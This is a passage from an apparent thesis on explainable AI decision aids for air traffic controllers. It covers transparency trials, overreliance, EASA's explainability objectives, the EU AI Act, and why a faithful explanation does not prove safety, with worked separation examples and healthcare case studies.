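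The thesis also includes a systematic review of 17 controlled experiments in safety-critical fields. Transparency generally seemed to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload, both when people responded to a system's proposals and when they supervised it. But the results varied with the task, the type of system, and how well designers had built the extra information into the main display.

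Navigators interpreting a system's display have a different task from controllers resolving a conflict. To understand what an autonomous ship is going to do, navigators mostly need information about its planned actions. Controllers may already understand the traffic and want only a workable turn.

Some researchers, including Skraaning and Jamieson, who have studied automation in nuclear control rooms, say that transparency takes different forms in different fields. A reactor operator might need to see which valve the automation is about to close and what condition must be met first. Even if such a display clearly helped, that would be little evidence about whether a heat map helps a controller.

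### Why the results disagree

Time pressure explains part of the difference. Planners working a day ahead can trace a decision back to a single flight, and they valued this. Controllers usually have only a few minutes to resolve a conflict. But time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because ARTIMATION's participants had up to a minute with each display and nothing else to do. The experts were probably thinking of their real job, where they would also have to monitor every other aircraft in the sector during that minute.

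Experience also affects how people respond to the advice. In the interviews, the experts compared the aid's solution with their own and expected the aid's to be better, while the students gave both solutions equal weight. The students rated the displays as more acceptable and trusted the advice more than the experts did. But some students began to doubt their own solutions when the aid's differed, so their openness may make them more likely to follow bad advice.

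The difficulty of the conflict has less consistent effects. Most of ARTIMATION's participants saw no use for the aid when only two aircraft were involved, as with A and B. They thought the black box could help with three or more. But they found the heat map and storyboard less useful in complex traffic, even though the reasons for a solution are hardest to see there. Both displays add more information and more clutter as the number of aircraft grows.

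Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different measures. Ratings measure what people like, questions during a paused simulation measure what they know, and brain recordings may measure how hard they are working. These measures can change in different directions in the same person, as the experts' brain responses and stated preferences may have done.

The word "explanation" also has more than one meaning. TAPAS controllers said they needed no further explanation, but their display already gave the aircraft, the time and the distance. They wanted descriptions and predictions of the traffic, not a description of the algorithm. MAHALO found no overall benefit from transparency, which is consistent with this, since its simplest display also gave controllers a solution they could check on the radar.

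The evidence suggests that transparency can improve an operator's understanding, especially when the job is to supervise an autonomous system. But no trial described here shows that explaining the algorithm helps controllers make better decisions when resolving conflicts.

### Making people think before they accept

Overreliance means accepting advice that the operator should have rejected. ARTIMATION's participants said that once controllers trusted a tool, they might follow its suggestions without checking, become less watchful and lose skills over time. An explanation can make overreliance worse if its mere presence reassures people, as in the invented case of 100 advisories.

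One remedy is to have operators decide on their own solution before they see the aid's, so that they have something to compare the advice with and can't simply adopt the first answer they see. But this takes time, and one of the main reasons for having an aid is to save the operator from working out a solution. It also conflicts with Cocchioni and colleagues' recommendation to give advice before the controller has decided. Having operators decide first would suit practice sessions better than busy traffic.

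Another option is to show explanations only on request. ARTIMATION's participants wanted the tools themselves on demand, and several controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' study wanted to be able to switch explanations on and off. This reduces clutter, but an operator who feels sure that a wrong advisory is right has no reason to ask for an explanation. In Kornowicz's income experiment, more than a third of the people who could open the evidence didn't do so in every round.

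Designers could instead show evidence against the advice as well as for it. In Le and colleagues' house-price experiment, this made people less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to reject correct advice. That may be a good trade-off where following wrong advice is much more harmful than rejecting correct advice.

It may be more practical to slow operators down only when the aid is uncertain. Suppose the aid marks 25 of the 100 advisories with explanations as doubtful, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Operators have to check these 25 before accepting them, and so accept only 20% of the wrong ones and 80% of the right ones of those 25. They treat the other 75 as before. On average, they would make 88 right responses instead of 82, and accept 6.5 wrong advisories instead of 14.

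The benefit depends on the marks being accurate. If the aid marked 25 advisories at random, the same checks would produce 81.5 right responses, slightly fewer than with no checks. Operators would still accept fewer wrong advisories (11.5), but they would reject more right ones. The five wrong advisories that went unmarked even when the marks were accurate are also a danger, because operators may assume that unmarked advisories are safe.

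Software could also explain more or less depending on the operator's condition. CORDIS reports that ARTIMATION built a prototype that uses brain signals to switch between levels of transparency according to workload and stress. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) also considers how adaptive assistants should select their explanations. Reducing clutter at busy moments makes sense, but a display that changes by itself gives the operator one more thing to keep track of.

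Designers should test whichever remedy they choose by planting wrong advisories among the right ones. Regular practice with such advisories might also be a remedy, since it would let controllers experience the aid's failures without waiting for a real one.

### Moving explanations to training and debriefing

Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving explanations out when controllers must decide very quickly. They would use explanations in training, debriefing, and while developers are still testing the tool. During live work, the display would only help controllers picture the problem. Some participants suggested that trainees start with the heat map or storyboard and move on to the simpler display once they understand the tool.

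TAPAS offers some support for this. Its users appreciated explanations while learning the system, but rarely looked at them once they understood its approach. Two of the controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed also said that finding out why the aid treats similar conflicts differently matters more after a shift than during one.

Trainees have time to ask questions and can see many examples of the aid's behaviour, including its mistakes. They could learn, for instance, that the aid tends to move as few aircraft as possible. ARTIMATION's experts noticed this about the genetic algorithm and said they would sometimes rather make small changes to several flights, so that no single flight loses too much time. A controller who knew this in advance would spend less time puzzling over such advice.

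But two of the controllers in that trial warned against introducing the aid too early in training. They said trainees might copy its strategies before developing their own, and would then have trouble noticing when its solution was poor.

Training also can't reveal a fault that arises during a shift, such as an out-of-date position for A. To notice the fault, the controller needs current information from the aid. If engineers retrain a learned aid, its users may have to relearn how it behaves.

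Cocchioni and colleagues recommend transparency for work without time pressure, and they also advise explaining disagreements. It is hard to follow both recommendations, because a controller in live traffic can disagree with the aid when only two minutes are left to act. There may only be time for a one-line reason, such as "level above occupied", with the full explanation left until the debriefing.

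Some controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' study liked the idea that an aid could help them write incident reports in a way that protected them. This is a risk in debriefing, because such a report might leave out the mistake that others need to learn from. A debriefing should also separate why the aid gave its advice from why the controller followed it, since only the controller can explain the second.

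The proposal is reasonable, but it rests mostly on what users said they would like. The closest evidence comes from Das and colleagues' restaurant game, where people who had seen the purpose of each step did better after the aid was removed. A proper test would train one group of student controllers with explanations and another without. Weeks later, both groups would use the same simple display in heavy traffic, with some wrong advisories included. The explanations would have been worth the training time if the first group rejected more of the wrong advisories without rejecting more of the right ones.

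## What do regulators require an aid to explain?

A decision aid has to satisfy a regulator before controllers can use it in live traffic. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes the EU's safety rules and certifies new equipment. It discusses explanations in most detail in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue came out in March 2024. EASA says the paper is not yet definitive guidance, so companies have no general duty to follow it. But the agency can make parts of it conditions for approving a particular product. In its 2023 AI roadmap, EASA said it was already doing this with earlier versions.

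### How much authority the aid has

EASA classifies AI systems by their authority over the work. At Level 0, software gathers and analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision. The higher levels need different amounts of explanation:

| Level | Who does what | EASA's example | Explanation the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system adds information without changing the job | Checking the levels an aircraft will climb through | Nothing beyond existing requirements |
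| 1B | The system helps the user decide | Suggesting the best diversion or route | Enough to support the decision |
| 2A | The system does its share of a fixed division of work | Detecting and resolving conflicts | Enough to cooperate |
| 2B | The system and the user adjust the plan together | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate |
| 3A | The system acts alone, but the user can override it | One person managing several drones | Enough to know when to override |
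| 3B | The system acts with no user | A fully automatic sector | None during operation |

An aid that produces "slow B by 20 knots" seems to belong at Level 1B if the controller decides whether to pass the advisory on to the pilot. It belongs at 2A if software sends the instruction while the controller supervises, because a Level 2 system takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight (EASA, 2026). But the concept paper lists conflict resolution as an example of 2A, so the maker of an aid that only advises might have to argue for 1B.

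Level 1 is also where most companies are likely to start. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035.

### Explanations for investigators and for controllers

EASA separates two kinds of explanation by audience. "Development and post-ops" explainability is for the engineers who build and check a model and for people who later investigate what it did. Operational explainability is for end users, who in air traffic are the controller and the control room supervisor. Developers may use the same method for both, but a chart that helps an engineer find a fault would still have to meet the operational objectives before it appeared on a controller's screen.

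Objective EXP-09 calls for recordings that investigators can use to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user. Recording should start automatically, no later than the aid itself, and continue until the aid stops. Investigators must be able to reconstruct the inputs and outputs in order. They should also be able to tell when cooperation between the user and the aid broke down, which may require recording the controller's voice or filming the workstation.

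If the controller slowed B and the aircraft still came too close, the recording could show whether the advisory appeared late, the controller acted on it late, or the aid had an old position for A. Engineers can also use such data for routine monitoring, for example to notice that traffic has become different from what the designers planned for.

Rules on explanation would be a bigger change for air traffic controllers' equipment than for pilots'. EASA's certification rules for large aeroplanes already require cockpit designs that help prevent crew errors and help crews manage the errors that still occur. The main EU regulation on air traffic services has no such requirement for equipment. A service that changes its system must assess the effect on people, but only as part of a safety assessment.

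### The ten operational objectives

The concept paper has ten objectives for operational explainability, numbered EXP-10 to EXP-19. They apply to the applicant, meaning the organisation that seeks approval.

Under EXP-10, the applicant describes the need to explain each output that matters to the user's task. A reminder that an aircraft is about to leave the sector may need no explanation, while a speed instruction probably needs one.

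EXP-11 requires a clear and unambiguous explanation that the user can understand in the context of the task and act on. Even "slow B by 20 knots" could be too ambiguous. The calculations for A and B use speed over the ground, but controllers normally assign the speed a pilot reads on an instrument. At cruising altitude, a 20-knot change on the instrument changes the speed over the ground by more than 20 knots.

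EXP-12 is about relevance. An explanation is relevant if the user can judge from it whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests six things it might include:

- the goal of the action
- the assumptions and context behind the system's training
- the system's reasoning in this case, such as the weight it gave each factor
- the parts of the situation it took into account
- any trade-off it made, for example between cost and risk
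- the sources of its data

All six describe the system or its inputs. Users in the TAPAS trials most wanted to see a prediction of what would happen if the controller followed the advice, and none of the six provides one. A display could include all six and still leave out the gap between A and B. It would then fail EASA's test of relevance, because a controller can't judge a speed change without knowing the separation it should produce. The test is therefore a better guide for designers than the list, which EASA offers only as a first set of examples.

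Under EXP-13, the applicant should set the level of detail according to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust in the system. An experienced controller may need less detail than a novice, and anyone short of time needs a concise explanation.

EASA's advice about trust is less convincing. It suggests that users with low trust might ask for more detail, which could build their trust and lead them to accept the aid's decision. But if the decision is wrong, they should reject it. Most of the controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed also saw no use for explanations from an aid they weren't yet sure of. EASA recognises elsewhere in the paper that an explanation warning of a malfunction won't increase trust, and shouldn't be expected to.

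Under EXP-14, the user should be able to adjust an explanation's level of detail if the system allows adjustment. Designers can also set a default or have the system adapt to the situation within fixed limits.

EXP-15 and EXP-16 require the applicant to define when explanations will be available and to let users ask for more. EASA counts training as a form of explanation, which it calls "latent explainability", because users can draw on what they learned to work out why the system is doing something. During operations, information should come before any action that affects the conduct of the flight or the traffic. But in a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and would have it given afterwards. It doesn't define "time-critical" in seconds.

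EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid. For most of the other objectives, EASA describes at least one way an applicant might comply, but it offers none for this one. An applicant would have to choose among the imperfect tests of faithfulness described earlier and persuade EASA that the choice was adequate.

The last two objectives cover the limits of the system. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed for, such as certain types of aircraft or a minimum quality of radar data. EXP-18 calls for training in what to do when the system leaves those conditions or its confidence falls. EXP-19 requires a warning of unsafe operating conditions in time for the user to correct the problem. Such a warning is close to a prescriptive explanation in Degas and colleagues' original sense, although it need not include the remedy.

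### A display for "slow B by 20 knots"

B must start to slow within 73 seconds, and the instruction and the pilot's response take 40 of them, so 33 remain for the decision. The display should count down from 33, since a countdown from 73 would encourage the controller to wait too long. It might read:

The aid recommends slowing B by 20 knots, so that it passes 5.3 miles behind A (4.7 to 5.9). The controller has 33 seconds to decide. The level above is occupied, but turning B would also work.

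The range in brackets covers errors of up to 5 knots in B's new speed. Its lower end is under the 5-mile minimum, so a careful controller might prefer the turn, which gives 5.55 miles. The applicant would also have to justify showing an advisory with so little margin. A "More" button could show the data sources, the weight given to delay and the other options the aid considered.

The table suggests evidence that the applicant might offer. EASA doesn't prescribe these tests.

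| Objective | What the aid provides | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-11: clarity | An instruction that states which kind of speed it means | Controllers read it and correctly state what B should do |
| EXP-12: relevance | The expected gap, its range and the occupied level | Controllers accept right advisories and reject planted wrong ones |
| EXP-13 and EXP-15: detail and timing | Three short lines and a countdown | Controllers decide in time in busy simulated traffic |
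| EXP-16: further detail | Sources, weights and other options on request | Controllers find what they need before the deadline |
| EXP-17: validity | "Level above occupied" only if that affected the advice | Engineers remove the traffic above B and check that the advice changes |
| EXP-19: unsafe conditions | A warning if A's position is out of date | Engineers delay or cut off the radar data in simulation |
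| EXP-09: recording | A log of inputs, advice and the controller's actions | Investigators reconstruct a simulated incident from the log |

An applicant would need evidence of both relevance and validity, because controllers might reject every wrong advisory by checking the gap on the radar screen, even if the aid's stated reasons were false.

### From guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first proposed regulation on AI. The notice is meant to prepare the industry for future requirements on "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* makes the second issue of the concept paper the basis for this work.

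The proposal keeps the classification by authority and covers systems at Levels 1 and 2. EASA told Halldale that operational explainability and human-centred design remain key elements, so that operators understand a system's limits and can step in safely. Systems with more effect on safety would need stricter assurance.

The main change is that the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI across aviation, whereas the concept paper was guidance for individual projects. The proposal would also initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be, and prohibit safety-related systems from learning while in use. Developers could still retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change. The ban on learning in use should make explanations easier to check, because an aid that kept learning might no longer behave as it did when engineers tested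 it or controllers trained with it.

EASA has also been reorganising its ethics objectives. In the agency's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller marks users' interaction with AI to move to explainability, and overreliance to move to human factors. Treating overreliance as a human factors problem makes sense because designers can test whether a display makes it worse.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that people should remain the only decision-makers, and that systems whose workings nobody can understand or trace are unsuitable for safety-critical work. It warns against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. This position would conflict with EASA's definition of Level 2, which includes automatic decisions under human oversight.

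None of this was binding law by September 2026. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* says the consultation was due to close in February, but AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that it closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. EASA had also not yet published a second proposal, planned for 2026, which is supposed to connect the general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation, including air traffic services. Until that proposal appears, the maker of a controller's aid can see what EASA wants in general but not exactly how it will fit into air traffic law.

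In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or logic. The second issue covers neither technique, so it doesn't cover Hawk or the system that steers around a no-fly zone. It probably doesn't cover Falcon either, since Waller's slides put search and optimisation methods in the same broad category as symbolic AI.

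### The EU AI Act

EASA's rulemaking responds to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13, on transparency, requires providers to design these systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. An air traffic service would be a deployer. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities, limits and known risks.

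Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much.

These duties are broader than EASA's operational objectives but less specific about what the screen must show. A provider could meet much of Article 13 with a good manual, but the controller on duty might not read it, even if the service's managers do. Article 14 is closer to the controller's needs, but it doesn't require the aid to show a reason beside every output.

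The duties apply indirectly in aviation. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation safety law so that future rules on AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The amendment covers certain areas of aviation, including air traffic management. EASA says its proposal should support AI in those areas and create a framework that other areas, such as aerodromes, could adopt later.

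An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 also delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists directly, such as safety components in electricity supply, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. A power grid aid could therefore face the duties directly from December 2027. For an air traffic aid, the timing depends more on when the aviation rules are ready.

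### Other countries and industries

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was part of the group that helped develop EASA's proposal, along with companies such as Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale. That may bring the two regulators' approaches closer together, but the proposal is not American policy. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles and has no equivalent of EASA's ten objectives. It distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in use, and warns against treating AI as if it were a person. EASA's concept paper is less consistent on that point. It calls future systems "teammates" but, to avoid personifying software, uses "situation representation" instead of "situation awareness".

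A 2024 joint paper on AI by nuclear regulators in the United States, Britain and Canada also offers principles, not detailed rules for an operator's display. A report on the website of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains why operators may need information about the aid as well as the reactor. Testing can't cover everything an AI system might do, so operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who recognise faults in the system as they emerge. An operator who sees only the recommended valve setting would have little chance of spotting such faults.

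Lefebvre Renard and colleagues say that railways use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it. They use the definition of explainability in ISO 22989, an international standard on AI terms, which is a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. A list of SHAP scores that people could understand might meet that definition and still fail EASA's test of relevance, because knowing the important factors isn't always enough to judge an action. ISO/IEC (2025) has since published a separate specification, TS 6254, on the aims and methods of explainability.

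Rail safety standards set numerical limits on dangerous failures. At the strictest level, a function must have fewer than one such failure per 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years of continuous operation. On the Copenhagen Metro, the equipment that prevents conflicting routes must meet this level, and train door control must meet the next one down. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues contrast these limits with the typical accuracy target for AI models, which is 80% to 99%. Even at 99%, a model is wrong once in every 100 outputs, although not every error is dangerous.

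### What the texts leave open

There is no comparable number for explanations. Suppose 18 of 20 controllers reject a planted wrong advisory after reading the aid's reasons. EASA's objectives don't specify whether that is enough, how many controllers the applicant should test, or how difficult the planted errors should be. The AI Act's requirement for "sufficiently transparent" operation doesn't resolve these questions either. A single threshold for all of aviation would make little sense, because poorly explained advice about a parking stand is less dangerous than poorly explained advice about a turn. But without thresholds for particular tasks, two applicants with similar aids could face different standards. Even a good test result would be only one part of a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use.

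The ten objectives also leave designers to balance detail against time, because none establishes whether relevance or timing takes priority. EASA acknowledges that a long explanation can slow the user down and a short one can leave out something important, and trials with controllers support the first concern. If the aid used one 15-word sentence for each of EASA's six suggested items, a controller reading four words a second would need about 22 seconds to read them, leaving 11 of the 33 seconds to check the traffic and decide. The three-line display has about 25 words and takes six or seven seconds to read, but it leaves out most of the six items.

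One solution is to choose an action that leaves more time. The 20-degree detour would give the controller about 110 seconds to decide instead of 33, and would delay B by only 1.5 seconds more. An aid might recommend the detour if it took into account the time the controller needs to understand its advice.

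## Why is a good explanation not proof of safety?

Suppose the aid advises slowing B to 460 knots and explains that B will then pass 5.29 miles from A. The explanation is faithful, because the aid did calculate that figure and did choose the speed for that reason. But the calculation assumes that A is flying at 480 knots over the ground. If a headwind has slowed A to 470, then A covers 7.83 miles a minute and B covers 7.67, so

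closest approach = |80·vB − 84·vA| / √(vA² + vB²) = |613.3 − 658.0| / √120.1 = 4.08 nautical miles

The aircraft lose separation even though the aid described its reasoning truthfully and the controller followed its advice. The gap falls below 5 miles if A is only about 2.5 knots slower than assumed. The displayed range of 4.7 to 5.9 miles excludes 4.08 because it covers errors in B's speed but not in A's. The other option on the display, a 20-degree detour, also fails, giving 4.30 miles instead of 5.55 with A at 470 knots.

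Assuming a constant speed is a simplification, and every model needs some. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends searching for "felicitous falsehoods", which are useful simplifications that aren't strictly true, and assessing whether each is "true enough". A constant speed for A is true enough when the aircraft are predicted to pass 20 miles apart, but not when the margin is 0.29 miles.

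### What a safety case has to show

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists the parts of a safety case as objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For an aid that advises on speed changes, the argument would have to show that the requirements are sound, that the aid performs well across its operating conditions, that something detects inputs outside those conditions, and that there is a fallback if the aid fails. Explanation helps much more with some of these than with others.

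An aid can fully meet a bad requirement, such as "keep aircraft 5 miles apart if they all hold their speed", which it satisfies by advising 460 knots for B. An explanation that includes "assumes A holds 480 knots" might prompt a controller to object, but the objection comes from the controller's knowledge of wind. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, point out that explanation methods describe a model without justifying it. The methods can show that an input has a large weight, but the people who chose the data and trained the model have to explain why it should. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, use the term "semantic gap" for cases that lack the conditions normally needed to specify a system's intended function completely. Air traffic control probably has such a gap, since much of what instructors mean by safe control depends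 on judgement.

Engineers need to test performance in many kinds of traffic and weather. A thousand successful runs in still air would not reveal the problem with A's headwind, even if each run came with a faithful explanation. Explanations can still help engineers choose better tests. If they show that an advisory depends heavily on A's speed, engineers should vary that speed.

Explanation helps least with detecting unfamiliar inputs. SHAP divides a risk score among the input features for any aircraft, even one unlike anything in the training data, and the bar chart looks just as tidy. Engineers need a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. An aid that justified its advice with the most similar past cases might help a little, because a controller could see that none of them closely matched the current one.

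A reason on the screen may help a controller notice that something is wrong, but it doesn't show that the controller, as the fallback, would have the time, skill and working equipment to solve the conflict. Engineers could test that by switching off the aid during busy simulated traffic.

Even a full safety case does not prove that a system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance because they are hard to write and review properly. A persuasive explanation could add to that false assurance. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), explanations can give a certifying authority confidence, but concrete methods for proving them correct were still lacking.

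### Finding faults before a system enters service

Explanation is most useful as evidence during development, when experts have time to compare what a model learned with what they know. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) cites a pneumonia detector that relied on marks specific to certain hospitals' X-rays instead of signs of disease. It also cites a model that learned that asthma patients had a lower risk of complications, without accounting for the aggressive care they usually receive. A faithful explanation would show that the model treats asthma as lowering the risk, and a doctor would see immediately that treating asthma patients less urgently on that basis could kill them.

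*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) works through a full example in which a neural network predicts whether a patient on a ventilator will be ready to have the breathing tube removed within the next hour. If doctors remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long prolongs the patient's risk of complications such as pneumonia.

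The researchers scored several types of model on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The chosen network scored 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree, both of which people can usually read. This is evidence against Rudin's view that readable models needn't be less accurate on data with clearly labelled columns, although more work on the simpler models might have narrowed the gap.

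They were unsure whether to train the network on patients whose tube had gone back in within 48 hours, since doctors might have removed it too soon. They trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The correct answer was to leave the tube in, and the network trained with the doubtful cases got it wrong. To find out which training cases were responsible, they used an influence function:

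influence of z = −∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is a training case and L is the network's error on a case. The gradient ∇L measures how that error changes as the network's weights change, and H measures how sharply the total training error curves around the trained weights. The result estimates how the error on the test patient would change if z counted slightly more in training. A positive value means z made the prediction worse. Using this estimate avoids retraining the network once for every case removed.

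Three of the 15 most harmful cases were patients whose tube had been put back in, so the researchers excluded that group. The group had changed overall accuracy only slightly, so an ordinary accuracy test might not have exposed the problem. But the researchers already suspected that this group was causing trouble, and they traced only one wrong prediction. Engineers could use the same method to find the recordings from which an air traffic aid learned to turn aircraft too late.

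Importance scores can also reveal differences between models that perform almost equally well. McDermid and colleagues compared two networks for the ventilator problem, with accuracies of 86.5% and 87.1%. Accuracy alone would have favoured the network that gave more weight to age and gender. The other relied more on things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of each breath and the ventilator's mode. McDermid and colleagues warn that ignoring age and gender doesn't make a model unbiased, but the scores can help a regulator ask good questions.

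Jia and colleagues organize their evidence as a tree-shaped safety argument. The top claim is that the model meets its safety requirement, and the branches follow the stages of development. They use explanations to support the branches on training and clinical validity. They leave the branches on data quality and correct software undeveloped, and see no role for explanation in showing that engineers built the software correctly. They conclude that explanation is "not enough to assure safety by itself" and that clinical trials will often be needed as well.

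### Investigating incidents

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) distinguishes understanding a system after harm from predicting and preventing future harm. Investigators have the easier task because they know which decision to examine. If A and B passed 4.08 miles apart, the log would show that the aid used 480 knots for A, and the radar recording would show 470. Investigators could then ask why the aid hadn't used the radar speed, and why anyone had approved advice with so little margin.

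McDermid and colleagues needed one or two minutes on a modest computer to produce each of their importance charts. That delay hardly matters in an investigation, but it is too long for a controller who has 33 seconds to decide.

Ward and Habli's argument pattern requires the right explanation method at the right time, in the right setting and format, for the right audience. An explanation that satisfies an investigator may not help prevent the next incident unless someone uses it to change the decision aid or how people work with it.

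### Hazards outside the model

System safety engineers argue that accidents come from poor control of a whole process, including its people, procedures and software, so an analysis of the model alone can miss the hazard. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach outside the control room, to welfare fraud detection in Rotterdam.

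The city's model used 315 facts about each person on benefits to help choose whom to re-examine. It led to 22% of the city's fraud investigations in 2019, and the city stopped using it in 2021. Buszydlik and colleagues identified five hazards and asked whether the best explanations imaginable could reduce each one. The last column adds possible equivalents in air traffic control.

| Hazard in Rotterdam | Could ideal explanations reasonably help? | Possible equivalent for A and B |
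|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable or biased data | No, beyond prompting staff to think about the data | The aid uses a planned speed for A instead of the measured one |
| People can't interpret the results | Yes | The controller can't tell why B should slow |
| The city doesn't tell people that a model selected them | No | Nobody tells the next sector that B has slowed |
| Complaints come late or not at all | Yes, by showing people what they could change or challenge | Controllers don't report bad advice |
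| The model selects people again after an investigation has cleared them | No | The aid keeps repeating advice that the controller has rejected |

A readable model wouldn't have solved this either, because 315 facts make 49,455 possible pairs, too many for anyone to check for unfair combinations. The researchers also tried a method for generating counterfactuals, but some of its answers changed as many as 70 facts about a person.

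The researchers stress that their findings depend on the context, so the study doesn't show that explanations would fail to address three in five air traffic hazards. A controller, for example, has expert knowledge of the traffic, while someone on benefits may know nothing about the model. The study also relied on public documents because the city declined an interview request, and the researchers say other analysts might have drawn the system's boundary differently.

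Their method transfers more easily than their results. The method is to ask whether an instruction could be missing, mistimed, in force for the wrong length of time, or unsafe in itself. The instruction to slow B might never reach the pilot because the radio frequency is busy. It might come after the 73 seconds have passed. The controller might leave it in force so long that the aircraft behind catches up with B. Or it might be unsafe because A is slower than expected. A faithful account of why the aid chose 460 knots would help only with the last problem, and only if it included the speed assumed for A.

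Safety also depends on how work is organised. No explanation on a screen could have corrected the night staffing that contributed to the Überlingen collision. Burton and McDermid (2023) make the related point in *Closing the gaps* that, in automated driving, AI working in an open environment creates complexity that makes safety harder to assure.

Looking at the whole system can also lead to better explanations. Ward and Habli describe a tool for diagnosing eye disease that uses two networks. One turns a scan into a map of the tissues, and the other makes a diagnosis from the map. Nobody has explained either network, but doctors can check the map because they use such maps themselves. An air traffic aid could similarly show the speeds it was about to use beside those measured by radar, so that controllers could see the difference between 480 and 470 before the aid gave any advice.

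### The operator as a safety net

Safety arguments for decision aids often rely on the operator to reject bad advice. To catch the error in A's speed, the controller would have to see which speed the aid had used, compare it with the radar, and realise that the difference mattered. A difference of 10 knots in 480 looks trivial, and few people could work out in 33 seconds that it reduces separation by 1.2 miles.

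Operators may also lose the skill to judge the system's advice, as controllers in the TAPAS trials feared. An explanation is little help to someone who can no longer work out their own solution to compare with the system's. Explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice.

The share of dangerous advisories that controllers catch can greatly affect the safety argument. Suppose one advisory in 1,000 is dangerous. If controllers catch 90% of these, one gets through for every 10,000 advisories issued. If they catch only 20% because they have so little time, eight get through. The safety case should assume a catch rate no higher than controllers have shown in trials with planted errors.

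The controller may still get the blame after an incident. The log would show that the aid gave its reasons and that the controller accepted advice they could have rejected, which looks like an informed decision. But it is normally unfair to hold people responsible for something they couldn't reasonably have known or prevented. Burton and colleagues use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where the normal conditions for holding anyone morally responsible are missing.

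Medicine has a similar dispute. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports the argument that clinicians may violate due diligence if they act on a prediction without knowing the factors behind it. That is a good reason to provide explanations, but an explanation can also lead others to expect more of the clinician without giving the clinician more time to check it. McDermid and colleagues say it is unclear whether a doctor who scrutinizes a prediction too little would breach their legal duty of care.

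They also argue that people remain answerable for the decisions made during development. For A and B, those people would include whoever chose the source of A's speed and whoever allowed a margin of 0.29 miles. An explanation that records only the controller's choice would leave out these people, who had months to consider the risk when the controller had half a minute.

### Why explanation still matters

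Withholding explanations would also be dangerous. Suppose a control centre starts using an aid to manage descending aircraft, although its designers built it for aircraft in level flight. Its advice might look normal for weeks. If the display included the words "assumes level flight", a controller could spot the misuse on the first day.

Testing also has limits that explanation might partly overcome. The strictest railway limit allows one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Showing with 95% confidence that an air traffic aid met this limit, by testing alone, would take about 300 million hours without such a failure, or some 34,000 years. A thousand simulators running at 100 times normal speed could finish in about four months, but they would cover only the situations their designers had thought to include.

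McDermid and colleagues doubt that assurance for machine learning will ever be as rigorous as assurance for conventional software, and they think explanation may therefore become more important. When a machine takes over decisions from people, seeing how it decides is one way to gain confidence in it. More recently, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, still found gaps to close before autonomous AI systems could match the integrity of conventional ones.

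An explanation is most useful for predicting failures in untested situations when it is the actual rule the aid follows. Engineers who know that an aid always assumes constant speed can predict that it will go wrong in changing winds, even if they have never tested it there. Post-hoc explanations are less reliable for this purpose. Ward and Habli report that even explanations that match a model closely can mislead, partly because several different explanations may fit equally well. Such an explanation may not hold in the untested situations where engineers need it most.

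### Runtime checks and formal verification

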